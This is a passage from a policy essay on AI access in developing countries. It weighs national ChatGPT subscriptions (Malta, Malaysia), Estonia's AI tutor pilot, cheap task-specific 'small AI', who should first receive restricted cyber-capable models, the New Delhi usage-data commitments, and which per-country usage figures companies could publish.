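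If the government bought Plus at full price for 100,000 workers chosen by lottery, it would pay $24 million a year. About 73,000 subscriptions would go to farmers, many of whom have no internet connection, and 5,000 to office workers. If a fifth of those office workers had tasks that needed more than the free plan, 1,000 people would benefit, at a cost of $24,000 each. Even if all 5,000 benefited, the cost would be $4,800 each, about nine years of average income.

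The same plan could be worth buying for a few people. If the government could find those 1,000 workers, who might be programmers, translators or university lecturers, it would pay $240,000 instead of $24 million. It could ask applicants to show work they could not finish on a free plan.

Most farmers would probably gain more from a field officer with a phone. If a phone costs $100 and data costs $3 a month, as assumed earlier, equipping an officer for a year costs less than a year of one Plus subscription, and the officer can pass on advice to farmers who never use a chatbot.

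Subscriptions make more sense where most people are online, many study or work at a computer, and $20 a month is still a lot of money. Freelance programmers in Lagos fit that description, although Nigeria as a whole doesn't.

### Malta's national subscription

OpenAI and the Maltese government announced an agreement in May 2026 to give residents the paid version of ChatGPT. *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens* (Min, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's first such partnership with a national government. According to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026), residents aged 14 and over take three online courses, on the basics of AI, AI in everyday life and AI for learning. Those who pass receive a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal.

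By early November, about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. The number who finished equals nearly 6% of Malta's population of about 570,000. Completions have slowed since the launch, from about 2,300 a week in the first seven weeks to fewer than 1,000 a week over the following four months.

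These figures cover only the course. The government doesn't appear to have published how many people use their subscriptions, or whether they use the stronger models and tools that Plus adds. A year of Plus costs less than 1% of an average Maltese income, so price probably wasn't what kept most residents from subscribing. The course may matter more than the subscription because it teaches skills, and the subscription gives people a reason to finish it.

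The government refuses to publish its contract with OpenAI, which it says contains commercially sensitive information, although the economy minister has offered to show it to an opposition member of parliament in confidence. If all 32,000 people had chosen Plus, their subscriptions would cost $7.7 million at the US price, but the government may have paid far less. Without the real figure, people outside the government cannot judge whether the money would have done more in schools or small firms.

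Malaysia's scheme could produce better evidence. The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026) reports that the scheme is for people aged 18 to 30. Malaysia has over seven million people of that age, so the scheme can cover only about one in seventy. If applicants outnumber places, a lottery would be a fair way to choose among them and would create a comparison group. The government could check a year later whether the winners had found better jobs or finished more courses than the applicants who lost.

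### Estonia's AI tutor

Students in Estonia already had chatbots, and the government worried that they would copy answers without learning much. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) cites a study from early 2024 in which 90% of upper secondary students had used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of teachers in the same study had never used AI in their work.

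AI Leap, a national programme launched in 2025, therefore did not try to increase use. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes an app based on ChatGPT that responds to a request for an essay by asking what the essay is for. The developers test it against 19 criteria for good tutoring written by Estonian educational psychologists. Estonia is a supported country for every major AI company, and teachers received premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts from August 2025, but schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal lessons until parliament changed the law in December.

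The pilot covers 154 schools, about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated their premium accounts. The student app had been available for two months, and 7,700 students had activated it. Just under half of those used it each week, which is less than a fifth of the students who could have. Most students were already using commercial chatbots, which give them the answer faster.

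The teacher figures are slightly inconsistent. Seventy-one percent of 4,900 is about 3,480 teachers, but Apolitical reports 3,523 weekly users, possibly because teachers who used both ChatGPT and Gemini were counted twice. Õpetajate Leht reports a higher rate, 95%, from a survey of nearly 800 teachers about the programme's training, but teachers who answer such a survey probably use AI more than those who don't.

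The pilot year cost €4 million, half of it from private partners. That is about €160 for each student and teacher, or about €550 for each of the roughly 7,200 people who used the tools each week in March, though the money also paid for training and research.

The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial of the app with Stanford University and OpenAI, with results due in late 2026. The trial will use chat logs, standardised tests and measures of students' motivation and persistence. Since most students already used ordinary chatbots, it will probably compare a guided chatbot with an unguided one rather than AI with no AI. This comparison is more useful to a ministry that can't stop students from using ChatGPT at home.

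OpenAI sells the model behind the app and also helps to evaluate it, so the university's role matters. Estonia also commissioned an independent analysis from the university's Centre for Ethics, which covered the app, data use and the technology partners. AI Leap publishes a summary of the analysis. Eurydice, the EU's education information network, reported in November that the programme was expanding into vocational schools.

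### OpenAI's other government partners

Estonia is one of the first partners in Education for Countries, part of the OpenAI for Countries programme. OpenAI (2026) has published early results for several of them:

- In Jordan, more than a million students and 100,000 teachers have "engaged" with an AI assistant called Siraj.
- In Kazakhstan, 84,000 educators finished training. During the first month, 44,000 educators used ChatGPT Edu and sent it 1.5 million prompts between them.
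- In Slovakia, more than nine in ten university educators surveyed reported higher productivity, saving around five hours a week.

Someone who asked a single question could count as "engaged". OpenAI reported in May that ChatGPT Edu "reaches" over 20,000 students in Estonia, but only 7,700 had activated accounts in March, so the larger number probably counts everyone with access.

Kazakhstan's figures are more informative because they count prompts. Active educators averaged 34 in the month, or about eight a week, which suggests regular but light use. Slovakia's figure of five hours saved a week is more than twice what American workers who use AI report, and nobody appears to have timed the work. People who found the tool useful were probably more likely to answer.

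None of these results measures what students learned. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) argues that researchers should follow learners' progress over time, not just their final exam results. A partner government could gather such evidence cheaply by giving the tool to half its schools a year before the others.

### Small firms and small AI

The World Bank reports that about 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and that the gap is wider for advanced uses. The Indian figure excludes informal businesses, where most Indians work.

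OpenAI's Greek programme for new companies picked 21 start-ups from 240 applications. All 21 already build their products around AI, so the programme provides little evidence on how to help a bakery or a garage.

Giving such firms a chatbot may not help them, since the AI adviser in the Kenyan trial left weaker businesses worse off. Small firms may need better records first. Ten Plus subscriptions cost $2,400 a year. That money could instead pay someone for a few days to move a firm's invoices and customer list out of paper files. A government that isn't sure which is better could offer subscriptions to one random group of firms and help with records to another, then compare their sales.

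The World Bank recommends "small AI", its term for cheap tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and conditions. It argues that most developing economies will gain more from these tools than from building frontier models, and that the tools can already help farmers, teachers and health workers where connections are poor. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's population but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, about a thirtieth of the world average per person. Lack of internet access, which affects some 900 million people there, is probably the bigger obstacle, because a connected clinic can use a model that runs in another country.

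Small AI also requires less judgement from its users, and judgement seems to have been the difficulty for the weaker Kenyan owners. A farmer has less to decide with a tool that identifies a leaf disease from a photograph and names one treatment than with a chatbot that offers twenty ideas.

The main objection is that small tools can become a reason to stop worrying about access to strong models. A tool that recognises ten common crop diseases can't help with others, and a nurse with an unusual patient may need the strongest model available. Small tools and stronger models work well together if the small tool handles routine cases on the phone and passes the rest to a stronger model, or to a person, when there is a connection. The World Bank's evidence for small AI is mostly a list of promising uses, so governments should test these tools as carefully as they would a national subscription.

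### Who should get restricted models first

Buying subscriptions can't provide access to a model that its developer withholds. When a company restricts a model because it could help attackers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, somebody has to decide who gets it first.

The case for admitting defenders first is that a few maintainers protect many people. One repair to Linux reaches phones, banks and hospitals even in countries with no approved organisation. A company can also watch a few hundred accounts more closely than a few hundred thousand, and can quickly close any account that is misused.

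The case for widening the list is that partners' repairs don't cover software that only one country uses, such as Malawi's tax system. In June, Anthropic chose members by how many people an attack would harm, which also favours large countries. Smaller countries may have few security engineers, so the model could help them more.

Anthropic could have reserved a place in Glasswing for one national cyber response team per country. Glasswing had about 200 members in more than 15 countries, so adding a team from each of the other United Nations members would have brought the total to at most about 375. If each member had a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one such breach over six months would rise from about 11% to 20%. The added risk is real, but Anthropic could close a breached account, and an attacker could expect an open-weight model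 of similar strength after six or seven months anyway. The benefit of early access shrinks over the same period, so a company that intends to widen its list should do it early.

A cheaper option is to share the results without sharing the model. An approved organisation could run the model on a foreign utility's code, with the utility's consent, and return a list of flaws and repairs. The utility would have to trust that organisation with its code, which some governments would not allow if the organisation were American. They might more readily accept regional centres, such as one for the African Union.

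Companies could also publish how many organisations they approve and refuse in each country, and how long they take to decide. These figures would show whether applicants in Kenya wait longer than those in the United States.

Governments can withdraw access too, as the United States did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Advance notice would protect foreign customers, but it would give attackers time to use a model that the government considers dangerous. Hospitals and utilities abroad can't count on notice, so they need a second model, perhaps an open-weight one, and should practise switching to it.

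### The New Delhi promise

Some of the missing data should come from AI companies. Several signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine signatories, none of them Chinese: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

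Kumar (2026) reports that the companies promised to publish "statistical insights" based on anonymised and aggregated usage data. Fortune (2026) says the aim is to help policymakers and researchers understand AI's effects, and IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* stresses evidence for policy. The other commitment concerns how well models work in different languages and cultures. If the companies publish test results for each language, they will supply the evidence for the language row of the table.

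The next summit is the natural time to check whether the companies have kept their promise. It will be in Geneva in 2027, according to the non-profit Partnership on AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published usage figures since February, but they also did so before they signed, so the promise may not have changed anything. Google, Meta and the Indian companies don't appear to publish similar country figures.

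Meta's absence matters most for poorer countries, because many people there use AI inside WhatsApp. The wording is also loose enough that a single chart of what people worldwide ask a chatbot could satisfy it. A government could not use that chart to find out how many of its teachers use a frontier model.

### Four figures worth asking for

| Missing figure | What each company would publish by country | What it would settle |
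|---|---|---|
| Paid share | Weekly users on each plan | Whether heavy use comes from a few keen subscribers |
| Model class | Share of messages answered by its strongest, middle and smallest models | Whether people use frontier models or only chatbots |
| Firm counts | Organisations with company or API accounts, by size and industry | Whether firms have access, or only individuals |
| Common denominator | Each count per 100 people aged 15 to 64 | How one company's figures compare with another's |

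Listing Pakistan's paid share beside its high place in OpenAI's ranking of reasoning tokens would show readers how small a group the ranking describes there.

A common denominator would make companies' figures comparable, but adding them together would double-count people who use more than one product. Suppose a country has 10 million people aged 15 to 64, of whom 1 million use ChatGPT and 600,000 use Claude. Between 10% and 16% use at least one of the two, depending on how many use both. If a household survey found that 30% of Claude users also used ChatGPT, the share would be 14.2%. Company data and surveys are therefore much more useful together, and a statistical office could measure the overlap by adding two questions to a survey it already runs.

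### Privacy, competition and the race up the rankings

Detailed figures can identify users. If only one bank in Eswatini has an API account, readers of a table that lists one bank there can probably work out which it is. AI companies can withhold small counts, as Anthropic does, but this removes the countries about which least is known. Combining data over longer periods would help. A country with 50 sampled conversations a week would reach Anthropic's threshold of 200 in four weeks, and the random error in its figure would halve. The figures would be less current, but a ministry planning a training programme doesn't need them weekly.

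Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold their paid share by country, since it would show competitors where a company earns its money. A statistical office could collect the numbers in confidence and publish only totals, as it does with other business data. Each total would have to cover at least three companies, because with two, each could subtract its own number and learn the other's. Publishing six months late would also make the data less useful to competitors.

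Better data could still do harm if governments treat it as a ranking of countries. Osborne warns that countries that fall behind may find the gap hard to reverse, and offers them OpenAI's programmes as a way to catch up. The warning may be right where ministries still rely on paper files, but a rise in the rankings is poor evidence that those ministries have digitised their records.

Countries can also raise their rankings easily, since a single visit to a chatbot makes someone a user in Microsoft's index. Suppose a country has 5 million people of working age, an AI User Share of 15%, and 400,000 civil servants who don't use AI. Ordering each of them to visit ChatGPT once a quarter would raise the true share to 23% without improving the work of any office. Measured depth, in contrast, can fall when access widens. Malta has just given subscriptions to thousands of people who will mostly use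 them lightly, which probably lowers its reasoning tokens per subscriber.

A useful policy could lower a country's ranking. If a health ministry gave rural clinics a small diagnostic tool that works offline, the tool would not be among the 19 products that Microsoft counts. The country's AI User Share would then fall if nurses stopped asking ChatGPT. The ministry would learn more by checking how many diagnoses were right than by tracking that share.
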